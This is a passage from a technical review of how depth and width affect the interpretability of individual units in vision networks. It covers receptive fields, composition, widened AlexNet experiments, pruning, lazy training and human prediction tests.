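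Newer image generators make it even harder to say which layer is best for finding a concept. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, often with a U-Net, a network that shrinks its maps and then enlarges them. *CASL* (2026) works where the maps are smallest, citing earlier experiments in which changes there gave the most meaningful edits. But *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a block in the enlarging half outlines the final scene most accurately. In *SharedSAE* (2026), a block in the shrinking half contributes most to the majority of concepts, but its share generally falls as the noise is removed, while the shares of later blocks grow. All three works study features that a separate model extracts from many channels, so their results may not apply to single units. But if a concept's location changes from one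 step to the next, no single depth can be the best place to look for it at every step.

### A larger view of the image

One proposed reason for the depth trend is the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a unit's response at one position. It grows with each layer. If $r_l$ is the side of the field after layer $l$, $k_l$ is the side of the layer's window, and $s_{l-1}$ is the number of image pixels between neighbouring positions in its input, then

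$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_{l-1}.$$

Every convolution in VGG-16 uses a three-by-three window. The receptive field of a unit is 3 pixels wide in conv1_1 and 3 + 2×1 = 5 pixels wide in conv1_2. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each two-by-two square. This widens the field to 5 + 1×1 = 6 pixels and doubles the spacing between neighboring units to 2 pixels, so the next convolution has a field of 6 + 2×2 = 10 pixels. The same calculation gives the values that *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists for every layer.

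These are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre in a bell curve, so the region that matters is much smaller. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) measured this region in a VGG-16 used as the base of an object detector, by covering small patches of the image and recording how much each unit's response changed.

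| Group | Units per layer | Pixels between positions | Receptive field of each layer | Measured field, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 1 | 3, 5 | not given |
| conv2 | 128 | 2 | 10, 14 | 10 |
| conv3 | 256 | 4 | 24, 32, 40 | 25 |
| conv4 | 512 | 8 | 60, 76, 92 | 54 |
| conv5 | 512 | 16 | 132, 164, 196 | 104 |

The theoretical receptive field of conv5_3 covers 77% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and a field of the measured size covers 22%.

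Receptive field size explains why the earliest layers have so few object detectors, since nobody could recognise a lamp from three by three pixels. It is also consistent with the results in the classifier's last layers, where the measured field grows from 78 pixels in conv5_1 to 104 in conv5_3 while the number of objects rises and the number of parts falls slightly.

But receptive field size alone doesn't produce object units. Zhou and colleagues (2014) measured the receptive fields of two AlexNets after the last convolutional layer and its pooling step. The average was 72 pixels in the scene network and 70 in the object network, yet the scene network had more object detectors. The generator is a more serious problem for this explanation, because the counterpart of the receptive field there is the part of the picture that a unit can affect, which is largest in the first layer, where object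 units are almost absent.

The scoring method may account for some of the absence of object units in the first layer. That layer's map is 4 by 4, so each position corresponds to a 64-by-64-pixel square of the generated image. Even if a unit controlled lamps, its map could hardly match the outline of a lamp, though it could match something as large as a ceiling.

### Objects built from parts

Another explanation is composition, in which each layer combines the previous layer's features into more complex ones. Zhou and colleagues proposed this in the extended Network Dissection paper to explain why object and scene detectors are more common in higher layers.

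Here is a simple case with invented numbers. Suppose one unit gives 1 for a car window and another gives 1 for a wheel, and both give 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the response to a window and $q$ the response to a wheel just below it. A unit in the next layer could compute

$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1.5),$$

which is 0.5 if both are present and 0 if either is missing. A further layer could add up the responses of several such units, for cars seen from the side, the front and the back, and so respond to cars from any angle. One layer with a very large window couldn't do this as easily, because each of its filters compares the image with a single pattern. Composition therefore requires several layers, and not just a larger view.

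Some support for this comes from Yu and colleagues, who compared how different layers of VGG-16 represent small patches of photographs. In conv4_1, patches with similar representations shared textures or simple shapes, such as animal fur, water or slanted lines. In conv5_3, they showed the same kind of thing, such as cars or dog faces, and the filters most active for cars responded to windows, wheels and bonnets. If the network assembles objects from parts, one would expect the peak for parts to come before the peak for objects, and it comes two layers earlier.

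The generator also fits this explanation if we think of it as running the process in reverse, with later layers breaking objects down into surfaces and edges. Its first layer has only one step to organise the random numbers, which may explain why few objects are recognisable there.

However, composition explains what a layer can represent, but not why single units would represent it. Randomly rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept everything the earlier layers had composed, but removed most of the unique detectors. The AlexNets trained without human labels had nearly the same layers as the supervised ones but relatively few object detectors, so something about the training must matter too.

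### Pressure from the training task

Training adjusts a network's units to help it produce the right answers, and the last layers have to supply information that separates the labels. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this determines which objects get detectors by counting the units that detect each object in a scene-trained AlexNet. The counts had a correlation of 0.54 with how often each object appeared in an annotated collection of scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. So the network seems to have detectors mainly for objects that help with its task, rather than for whatever is common.

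The influence of the task also grows with depth. In the same work, the researchers ran about 200,000 images, half of them from ImageNet, through the scene network and the object network, and took the 100 images that activated each layer most. In an early layer, 47 of the 100 came from ImageNet for the scene network and 55 for the object network, compared with 24 and 78 in the second fully connected layer. This is good evidence that later layers adapt more closely to the labels, but a unit can be useful for a task without being easy to name.

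The kitchen generator shows that object units can form without labels, though its task may have encouraged them, since a convincing kitchen needs ovens and cabinets. In *GAN Dissection*, changing how a generator was trained also changed the units in the same layer. When the judging network received statistics about whole batches of images, the number of different objects, parts and materials represented by units in layer4 rose by more than 40%.

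A network that only removes noise gives a more mixed result. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a U-Net on ImageNet pictures without their labels. Its middle block has 512 channels and a receptive field of 84 pixels, larger than the 64-pixel images. Some channels responded to only a few images, such as dog faces or a bird on a branch, but others responded to most images and were harder to interpret. When the researchers grouped images by their channel averages, the groups only partly matched object categories. Dogs, for instance, were grouped by pose rather than breed. So even a deep layer whose receptive field covers the whole image may organise images in a way that doesn't match our object categories.

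I think the most plausible account combines all three mechanisms.

A large enough receptive field makes object detectors possible, and several layers of composition let those detectors respond to an object despite differences in its appearance. The task determines which objects are useful to detect. None of these factors explains why a feature should align with a single unit.

### Better names for objects

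Part of the depth trend may come from how interpretability was measured. The concept list in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* has no textures, and about 98% of it is objects and parts. Units for patterns such as fur or slanted lines seem to be common in the middle of VGG-16, but they can match only a material, a colour or an object that happens to overlap with the pattern. The list therefore favours the layers that represent objects, which are at the end of the classifier and in the middle of the generator.

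The list also has no scenes, which makes another of the group's results harder to interpret. Units that were important for many scene classes matched concepts better than units important for one class or none. This could be because widely shared features are easier to name, or because the list lacked labels for units specific to one scene. A unit that responded to ski resorts as a whole, for example, would have had no label to match, however clear its meaning.

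*GAN Dissection* estimates how much a list can miss. For each of the 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator, five to nine people described the highlighted patches in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method had no confident label for 47 of these, or 23%. One of the 47 responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, which people recognised easily but the list didn't include.

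Researchers can match units between networks instead of relying on a list of objects. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for units in image generators and in other vision models that respond at the same places in the same pictures. Besides heads and hands, the matches included contours and shading, which such a list would miss. Units without an object name can therefore still have a consistent role, though people might not find all of them easy to understand.

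People also tend to name objects when they describe units. In the human ratings of AlexNet, two units in the first layer counted as object units, although each covers only 11 by 11 pixels of the image. Zhou and colleagues report that other raters accepted those descriptions only half the time, compared with 92% of the time for the colour units in the same layer.

The move towards objects in the later layers of classifiers is probably real, because the naming bias can't explain all the evidence. The number of objects rises from 28 to 51 between two layers of equal width that the group scored with the same list, and removing object units changes what both networks do.

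## Widening one layer of AlexNet from 256 to 2,048 units

To test width separately from depth, Bau and colleagues widened a single layer of AlexNet and counted its concept detectors again. They called the experiment preliminary, but it is the most direct test of width in a convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues later added a version with most of the other layers widened too.

### The wide networks

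A standard AlexNet ends with three fully connected layers, which turn the output of conv5, the last convolutional layer, into a score for each class. The group removed these layers and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They then added global average pooling, which reduces each unit's activation map to its average, and one final layer that computes the class scores from the 768 averages. If $A_k(u,v)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at one of the map's $N$ positions, the score of class $y$ is

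$$s_y = b_y + \sum_{k=1}^{768} w_{y,k}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v),$$

where training sets the weights $w_{y,k}$ and the constant $b_y$. The group named this network AlexNet-GAP-Wide. In AlexNet-GAP-WideAll they also tripled every earlier convolutional layer except conv1. Both networks learned to classify the scenes in Places365.

| Network | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | Accuracy against standard AlexNet |
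|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 | |
| AlexNet-GAP-Wide | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 768 | about 0.5 points lower |
| AlexNet-GAP-WideAll | 96 | 768 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 768 | about 0.5 points higher |

Conv5 of AlexNet-GAP-Wide had many more detectors than conv5 of the standard network, and they covered many more concepts. AlexNet-GAP-WideAll had more unique detectors throughout its convolutional layers. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, didn't significantly increase the number of unique concepts, so almost all of the gain came between 256 and 768 units.

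### Did the average unit become more interpretable?

The standard network gives a baseline for checking whether the share of detectors rose along with their number. On a results page from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the group worked, 99 of the 256 conv5 units in an AlexNet trained on Places205 are detectors, and they cover 61 concepts. That is 39% of the units, and 24 concepts per 100 units. To match these figures, a layer of 768 units would need 297 detectors covering 183 concepts. (The baseline for Places365 may be slightly different.)

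Conv5 of the wide network may well have reached 297 detectors, but it is unlikely to have kept the same number of concepts per unit. Tripling the 40 different objects that MIT CSAIL (2017) counted in the standard network would give 120, but ResNet-152 detects only 84 with 2,048 units. If the number of unique concepts stays the same while the layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units, the number of concepts per unit falls by 62%.

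The experiment is therefore good evidence that a wider layer can contain more interpretable units and more kinds of them, but it gives little reason to think that a unit picked at random from the wide layer is more likely to be interpretable.

The plateau alone doesn't show how many of the units beyond 768 are detectors. They might all detect concepts the layer already covered, or none of them might be detectors. The number of detectors and the number of concepts can change separately, as they did during the Places205 network's training. Early on, MIT CSAIL counted 88 detectors (34% of the units) covering 29 concepts. After 1.2 million training steps, it counted 102 detectors (40%) covering 64 concepts.

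A fairer comparison would draw 256 units at random from the wide layer and count the concepts they cover. If $m_c$ of the layer's $n$ units detect concept $c$, the expected number of concepts in a sample of 256 is

$$\sum_c \left[1 - \binom{n-m_c}{256} \Big/ \binom{n}{256}\right].$$

In a random sample of 256 units from a layer of 768, a concept that only one unit detects has a one in three chance of appearing, and a concept with three detectors has a 70% chance. If the expected number of distinct concepts in the sample were well above the standard network's count, the wide layer would detect more concepts than the standard layer for the same number of units. Calculating the expected number requires only the list of labels for the wide layer, and no further training.

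### The network also lost its fully connected layers

The wide networks not only have more units but also lack AlexNet's fully connected layers. Slides from MIT CSAIL report that removing these layers lowers accuracy by 2 to 3% and eliminates 90% of the parameters. AlexNet-GAP-Wide lost only about half a point of accuracy, so the extra units may have partly compensated for the missing layers.

The new ending could also affect interpretability directly. A fully connected layer can treat the same unit differently at each position in the image and combine it with others in complicated ways. In the pooled network, each unit contributes to a class through a single weight. This may encourage units that are evidence for a class wherever in the image they respond, such as a bed detector for bedrooms. Bau and colleagues found that even a smaller change, keeping the fully connected layers but training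 them without dropout, gave conv5 more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

The experiment did not include an AlexNet with global average pooling and the original 256 units in conv5, so there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from width. This problem affects the plateau less, because the networks with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units presumably all end in global average pooling.

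The plateau has a different weakness, because the group published little about it. Neither paper plots the counts for 1,024 and 2,048 units, and the project page of Bau and colleagues lists only two wide networks among its results. The papers also describe no statistical test, so "significantly" seems to be informal.

The group reports no repeat runs for the wide networks. Repeat runs of the standard AlexNet gave similar counts, so a large increase at 768 units is unlikely to be due to chance, but a small increase between 1,024 and 2,048 units could easily go unnoticed. The results also come from one architecture and one dataset, and AlexNet was already old by 2017.

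### Why the number of concepts might stop rising

Bau and colleagues offer two explanations. AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate the factors that make up an image, or only a limited number of separate concepts may help classify scenes.

One could test the capacity explanation by keeping the scene task and improving the rest of the network. All the units of a wider conv5 still take the same 384 channels of conv4 as input, so if conv4 doesn't carry the information needed to recognise, say, a chandelier, adding conv5 units won't help. If conv4 is the limit, the plateau should rise when conv4 is wider or when the network has more layers. AlexNet-GAP-WideAll would be a natural starting point, with its conv5 widened to 2,048 units.

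Training the same network on a broader task would test the task explanation. The group had already trained a standard AlexNet on ImageNet and Places365 combined. If wide versions trained on that mixture kept gaining concepts beyond 768 units, the scene task had probably limited the number of concepts.

Some existing evidence favours capacity, rather than the scene task, as the limit on how many objects the units detect. ResNet-152 detects 84 objects, so the task can make use of at least that many. If the wide AlexNet levels off well below 84, the task can't be the limit, but levelling off near 84 would be consistent with either explanation.

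A shortage of labels is a less likely cause. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* lists 269 Broden concepts matched by the learned directions in ResNet-18, including 165 scenes and 66 objects. That is more than four times the 61 matched in the standard AlexNet. Broden still has many unused concepts at that point, although it could lack labels for some of what the additional AlexNet units detect.

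Training may also simply fill a wide layer with units it doesn't need. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, looked for two kinds. A prunable unit is one that can go without much change to the network's answers, and a redundant unit is one whose activations are a weighted sum of those of other units in its layer. A simple construction shows how a network can be wider and compute nothing new. If the last hidden layer has activations $u$ and output weights $\theta$, one can duplicate the layer and give the copy zero weight:

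$$[\theta, 0]^T [u, u] = \theta^T u.$$

The wide network produces exactly the same outputs as the original. Its layer has twice as many detectors, but the same number of unique concepts and the same share of interpretable units. If the added units are unrelated to $u$ instead of copies, the outputs still don't change, but the new units need not match any concept, so the share of interpretable units can fall.

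Trained networks show a similar but weaker effect. Casper and colleagues trained several architectures at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size, including AlexNet on small images and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. To measure prunability, they switched off random units until a fifth of the network's predictions changed. To measure redundancy, they calculated how many independent patterns of activation account for 95% of the variation in a layer. In almost every case, doubling the width more than doubled the numbers of both prunable and redundant units.

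The number of remaining units also increased, but it less than doubled. This fits a slowing rise in the number of concepts better than a fixed ceiling. However, the link to concepts is indirect because Casper and colleagues didn't use Network Dissection. Two dog detectors that respond to different dogs are not redundant by their definition, but Network Dissection would count them as one concept.

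If redundancy is part of the cause, discouraging it should yield more detectors without extra width. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a training method that makes a layer's channels less correlated. A ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet with this method had more detectors in every layer tested than an ordinary ResNet-34. Both networks had the same architecture and task, so these alone do not determine the number of detectors. But the paper defines "unique detectors" as channels that pass the 0.04 cut-off, so it may have counted detectors rather than different concepts.

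### Width in newer networks

*Frivolous Units* also contains the closest later test of width and interpretability. Casper and colleagues suspected that unneeded units would make wide networks harder to interpret. They generated feature visualizations for ResNet-18s at a quarter of the usual width and at four times that width, and for Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, at a quarter of its usual width and at full width. They measured how much neighbouring pixels differ in each image, on the assumption that smoother images are easier to interpret.

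The thin network had smoother images in some layers, and the wide network had smoother images in others. Depth also made no consistent difference to the number of unneeded units. Smoothness is a weak substitute for asking people, because a smooth image can be meaningless and a detailed one can clearly show a dog. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that widening a network makes its average unit easier or harder to understand.

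### Removing weights instead of adding units

Pruning, the opposite of widening, removes parts of a trained network. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) used it to test whether the many unnecessary weights in a large network help or hinder interpretability. Removing them might expose a simpler network, or force the network to compress its concepts into fewer connections, making those concepts harder to identify.

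They pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each round. (Their text has "highest", evidently a slip, since the method they cite removes the smallest.) After each removal, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, so that it could learn different features. After $n$ rounds, $0.8^n$ of the weights remain. At several stages they ran Network Dissection on the 2,048 units of the last group of layers, with a slightly stricter cut-off of 0.05. They repeated the procedure from three sets of random starting weights.

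| Weights remaining | Accuracy | Concept detectors and unique concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 16.8% | matches the original | about as many as in the original |
| about 10% | one point lower | gradually declining |
| below 10% | falls more steeply | declining further |

Detectors began to disappear at about the same point as accuracy began to fall, after eight rounds. Detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler concepts. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

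Neither of the predicted effects occurred, so unnecessary weights seem neither to help nor to hinder interpretability. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a comparable result for a vision transformer, a non-convolutional image network. Pruning divided the network's weights into more separate groups but didn't do the same for its computation.

Widening AlexNet added both units and weights, so either could have produced the new detectors. Frankle and Bau removed more than four fifths of ResNet-50's weights but kept all 2,048 units, and the network lost no detectors. The additional units are therefore the more likely reason, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two experiments used different networks and training images.

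A true reversal of the AlexNet experiment would remove whole filters, which Frankle and Bau left for future work. They thought the network might become less interpretable as it lost room for intermediate features. Alternatively, if the removed filters were never needed, the same detectors would remain and make up a larger share of the narrower layer. The AlexNet plateau suggests the second outcome for unique concepts, at least as a layer shrinks from 2,048 units to 768.

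## Narrow and wide networks on small images: a case where width made single units harder to read

Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer gave it more concept detectors. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) widened a later layer by a much larger factor and found that its individual units became harder to understand. But combinations of units remained readable, and the wide layer seemed to hold more information about the image.

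### The networks

Each network had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Gilboa and Gur-Ari examined the neurons of the first fully connected layer, which come just before the class scores. These neurons combine information from the whole image and have no activation map, so the results may not apply to convolutional channels.

| Training images | What they widened | Narrow layer | Wide layer | Accuracy, narrow | Accuracy, wide |
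|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | the fully connected layer | 20 | 2,048 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Translated MNIST | the fully connected layer | 20 | 2,048 | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | that layer and every convolutional layer | 64 | 2,048 | 83% | 82% |

MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For translated MNIST, Gilboa and Gur-Ari took 1,785 of the digits and made 28 copies of each, one for every possible sideways shift, with pixels that left one edge reappearing at the other. The network still had to classify the digit, so it did not need to track the shift.

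The accuracies are too similar for performance to explain the difference in readability. But all three tasks have only ten classes, so even a layer of 20 neurons has two per class. Sharing neurons between unrelated features was therefore less necessary than it would be for a layer of that size on ImageNet.

### Activation atlases

An activation atlas is a map of the patterns of activity that occur in a layer, with each pattern drawn as an image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) introduced the method for GoogLeNet, on the grounds that networks rarely use a neuron in isolation. It compares single neurons to letters and their common combinations to words. Gilboa and Gur-Ari's version has five steps:

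1. Run every training image through the network and record the layer's activations. In the wide layer, each image gives a vector of 2,048 numbers.
2. Place each vector as a point on a flat map with UMAP, a method that keeps similar vectors close together.
3. Divide the map into 15 by 15 cells and average the vectors in each cell. Then "whiten" the averages, which means rescaling them so that the directions in which the layer varies most don't dominate.
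4. For each average $v$, synthesise an image whose activations point in the same direction. At each adjustment, the computer shifts, resizes and rotates the image a little so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.
5. Put each image in its cell.

If $h$ is the vector of activations that the synthesised image produces, and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$, step 4 looks for an image that maximises

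$$(h \cdot v)\,\max(0.1,\ \cos\theta)^4.$$

The first factor rewards strong activity along $v$, and the second penalises activity in other directions.

To visualize one neuron, Gilboa and Gur-Ari replaced $v$ with a vector that is 1 for a randomly chosen neuron and 0 for the others, so $h \cdot v$ is that neuron's activation.

### Readable directions and unreadable neurons

In the narrow MNIST network, the images for single neurons resembled digits and were about as readable as the atlas. In the wide network, the single-neuron images were not readable, although the atlas was more detailed and had separate areas for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. On translated MNIST, the points for each digit formed a ring, and the position on the ring matched the shift. The wide CIFAR-10 network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. Single neurons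 were again easier to read in the narrow networks.

These judgements are Gilboa and Gur-Ari's own impressions of synthesised images. They report no test with other people or with labelled concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later found that synthesised images help people predict a unit's responses less than real images do. Even if a neuron's synthesised image looks like noise, the photographs that activate it most could still share an obvious theme.

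The formula in step 4 may also have made the comparison unfair. If all $n$ neurons in a layer are equally active, the cosine of the angle between $h$ and any one neuron's direction is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.22 for 20 neurons but 0.022 for 2,048. The second factor has a floor of 0.1, and below it the factor stops responding to changes in the image. So the search may have favored images that activate the chosen neuron and little else in the narrow layer, but images that activate it along with many others in the wide layer. Atlas directions are less prone to this because they come from the activations of real images.

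The method probably doesn't explain everything. An atlas of an untrained network was unreadable, so averaging the activations of real images isn't enough to produce readable pictures.

Even if the single neurons were harder to read, this wouldn't contradict the higher count in the widened AlexNet. If all 20 neurons in the narrow layer were readable, the wide layer would need only 21 readable ones, or about 1% of its 2,048, to have more. Ten neurons picked at random from that wide layer would then have a 90% chance of including no readable ones.

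### Using the layer for a new task

Gilboa and Gur-Ari next tested whether the extra structure in wide layers is useful. They trained networks on one task, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a second task. If accuracy on the second task is high, the frozen layers' activations must contain the information needed for that task in a form that a simple classifier can use.

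In the first experiment, fully connected networks learned to identify the shift of each translated digit, and the retrained layer then classified the digit itself. Accuracy on the shifts hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the digits improved greatly as width rose from 250 to 2,000. However, Gilboa and Gur-Ari kept the number of parameters roughly constant by making the narrow networks deeper. The narrowest had 20 hidden layers and the widest had one, so the narrow networks may have lost information about the digits because of their depth.

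Some of the improvement reflects the size of the layer. Accuracy rose quickly up to a width of 784, the number of pixels in each image, where it matched a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels. Beyond that it rose more slowly. Gilboa and Gur-Ari take the further rise as a sign that wide networks learn useful features, but a wide layer of random ReLU neurons can also beat a linear classifier on pixels. A comparison with an untrained layer would have strengthened the argument.

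The second experiment used convolutional networks and 7,500 images from CIFAR-100, which has both broad and narrow labels. The networks learned to distinguish aquatic mammals, fish and flowers, and the retrained layer then had to distinguish 15 narrower classes, such as dolphins and otters. On average over five training runs, width again made little difference to accuracy on the original task but improved it on the new one. This is decent evidence that wide layers make more information available, but it doesn't show whether any single neuron is readable.

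### Information spread over many neurons

Gilboa and Gur-Ari's main explanation is that a wide layer spreads information over all its neurons (a distributed code), so each neuron carries a smaller share. They had expected that a small subset of the wide layer's neurons might behave like the narrow layer, because other researchers had removed most of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But they found no such subset, and the typical image activated many neurons.

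Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, measured this kind of spreading. They switched off all but a random subset of the neurons in a network's last hidden layer and measured accuracy without retraining. In a convolutional network with 512 such neurons trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 random neurons were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. The activations of those 100 also predicted those of the full layer almost perfectly. Doimo and colleagues conclude that additional neurons contribute new features up to a critical width, and after that mostly repeat existing features with some independent noise.

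This may explain why widening helped on new tasks. The critical width was about 50 on a digit task and 100 on CIFAR-10, while Gilboa and Gur-Ari's narrow layers had 20 and 64 neurons, so widening them could still add new features. The comparison is rough because the critical width depends on the network and the data. The redundancy also appeared only in networks trained to zero error with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and Gilboa and Gur-Ari don't mention using weight decay.

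Spreading information over many neurons doesn't necessarily make them unreadable, though. If half of a layer's neurons responded to horses and the other half to ships, the layer would be extremely redundant, but every neuron would still be easy to understand.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, report that how a wide layer distributes information depends partly on its nonlinearity. They combined mathematical analysis with simulations of wide, fully connected networks that learn features. With an S-shaped nonlinearity, large groups of neurons responded to the same combination of classes. With ReLU, a few neurons responded strongly to one class each, while the rest carried little information about the task. A ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on three kinds of digit, had three of these specialised neurons, one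 for each digit.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari's networks also used ReLU. In a layer with only a few specialised neurons, a random sample would consist almost entirely of unreadable ones. The unspecialised neurons are still active, so the lack of sparse activity doesn't rule out a few specialised ones. But van Meegen and Sompolinsky's results rely on an uncommon form of regularisation whose strength depends on the amount of training data, so an ordinary network may not develop specialised neurons.

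### Lazy training

Another possible explanation is that the neurons in a very wide layer barely change during training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this "lazy training". A simplified calculation shows how a network can learn a task this way. Suppose its output is

$$f = \frac{1}{n^s}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k h_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, $a_k$ is its output weight, and $s$ sets how much the sum shrinks as the layer gets wider. If training moves every term $a_k h_k$ by an amount $\delta$ in the useful direction, the output changes by $n^{1-s}\delta$. When $s = 1/2$, changing the output by 1 requires a $\delta$ of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.22 for 20 neurons and 0.022 for 2,048. When $s = 1$, each term must move by 1 whatever the width.

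Gilboa and Gur-Ari used the usual random starting weights for their last layer, which correspond to $s = 1/2$. With these weights, a wide enough network can learn its task while each neuron stays close to its random start, and a nearly random neuron is unlikely to be readable.

Width matters only through its effect on the scaling, however. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the neurons' weights clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When it was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the error fell. The width was the same in both cases, but only the network with the 0.1 multiplier had neurons that matched the features of the task.

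Completely lazy training would explain the unreadable neurons but not the readable atlases. Gilboa and Gur-Ari suggest a way to explain both. The last layer computes ten class scores, so it uses at most ten of the 2,048 dimensions of the activation space. Tiny coordinated changes in many neurons could add up to a large change in those dimensions. The layer could then have readable directions even though its neurons are nearly random. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) similarly defines features that evolve during lazy training. Gilboa and Gur-Ari left their idea for future work and don't report how far their neurons moved.

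Their networks probably weren't completely lazy. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks lose accuracy when forced to train lazily. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that fully connected networks generally did better when lazy, but convolutional ones didn't. The wide CIFAR-10 network was only one percentage point less accurate than the narrow one, which would be surprising if the wide network had learned no features.

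### How the learning rate affects features in wide networks

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also determines how much a wide network's features change. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved that with standard starting weights, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ to keep training stable as the width $n$ grows towards infinity. In that limit the network stops learning features. They proposed a different way to scale each layer's weights and learning rate, the maximal update parametrization (µP), so that features change by a similar amount at any width.

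Practical networks with standard starting weights do learn features, though, and often work best with larger learning rates than this theory allows. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the difference to the way classifiers measure error. Most use cross-entropy, which first converts the class scores to probabilities, so very large scores don't make training unstable. If the learning rate is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1, the activations after the first layer change by an amount proportional to

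$$n^{1/2-\alpha}.$$

The amount doesn't depend on width at $\alpha = 1/2$, but falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ at $\alpha = 1$. Haas and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, Gilboa and Gur-Ari used cross-entropy and a learning rate of $1/n$, so $\alpha$ was 1. According to the formula, activations would change about 5.7 times less at width 2,048 than at width 64. The formula assumes a fixed number of training steps as the width grows, and the real networks trained for about 39,000 steps, so the difference may have been smaller. Still, the wide network's learning rate was 32 times lower, which may partly explain why its neurons were harder to read.

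This doesn't explain the MNIST results as easily. Both MNIST networks had a learning rate of 0.01, and only one layer was wider, whereas in the theory all the hidden layers widen together. The starting weights could also matter. Casper and colleagues widened AlexNets that differed only in the scale of their starting weights. With one scale, widening mostly added units that could be removed, and with the other it mostly added redundant ones.

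A fairer test of width would use µP, so that features change by similar amounts during training in narrow and wide networks. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18s of different widths this way on CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million small images. After training, the values of units in the last block, measured before the nonlinear step, had almost the same distribution at every width. This agrees with the theory that units in a sufficiently wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution.

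If readability follows the same pattern, widening a layer would leave the share of readable units unchanged, so their number would grow in proportion to the width. Vyas and colleagues didn't test readability, and two units with the same distribution of values can respond to very different images. Researchers could test the idea directly by repeating the CIFAR-10 comparison with µP and asking people to predict the responses of randomly chosen units.

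## People tested on 767 units from nine vision models

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of how well people can predict a unit's responses and applied it to GoogLeNet. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the same test on 767 units from nine vision models. One of the nine is a wider version of another, and the units come from many depths, so the results are relevant to both width and depth.

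### The forced-choice test

In each trial, the participant studies nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new photographs, the query images, activates the unit more strongly. The query images come from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. The participant rates their confidence from 1 to 3 and then sees the correct answer.

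Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Borowski and colleagues found that people scored close to this in trials without reference images, so the query images alone don't reveal the answer.

A score of 0.8 means that people chose correctly in 80% of trials, which is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a participant recognises the right answer in a fraction $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected score is

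$$k + \frac{1-k}{2},$$

which is 0.8 when $k$ is 0.6. An average of 0.8 over many units can also hide large differences. Every unit might score 0.8, or 60% of them might score 1 while the rest are at chance.

### Real images and synthesised ones

Borowski and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether feature visualizations help people, and they included real photographs as a baseline. People did better with the photographs. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks were right in 92% of trials with real reference images and 82% with synthesised ones, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with the real images. In a second experiment, 23 people were right in 91% of trials with real images and 72% with synthesised ones. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the experts.

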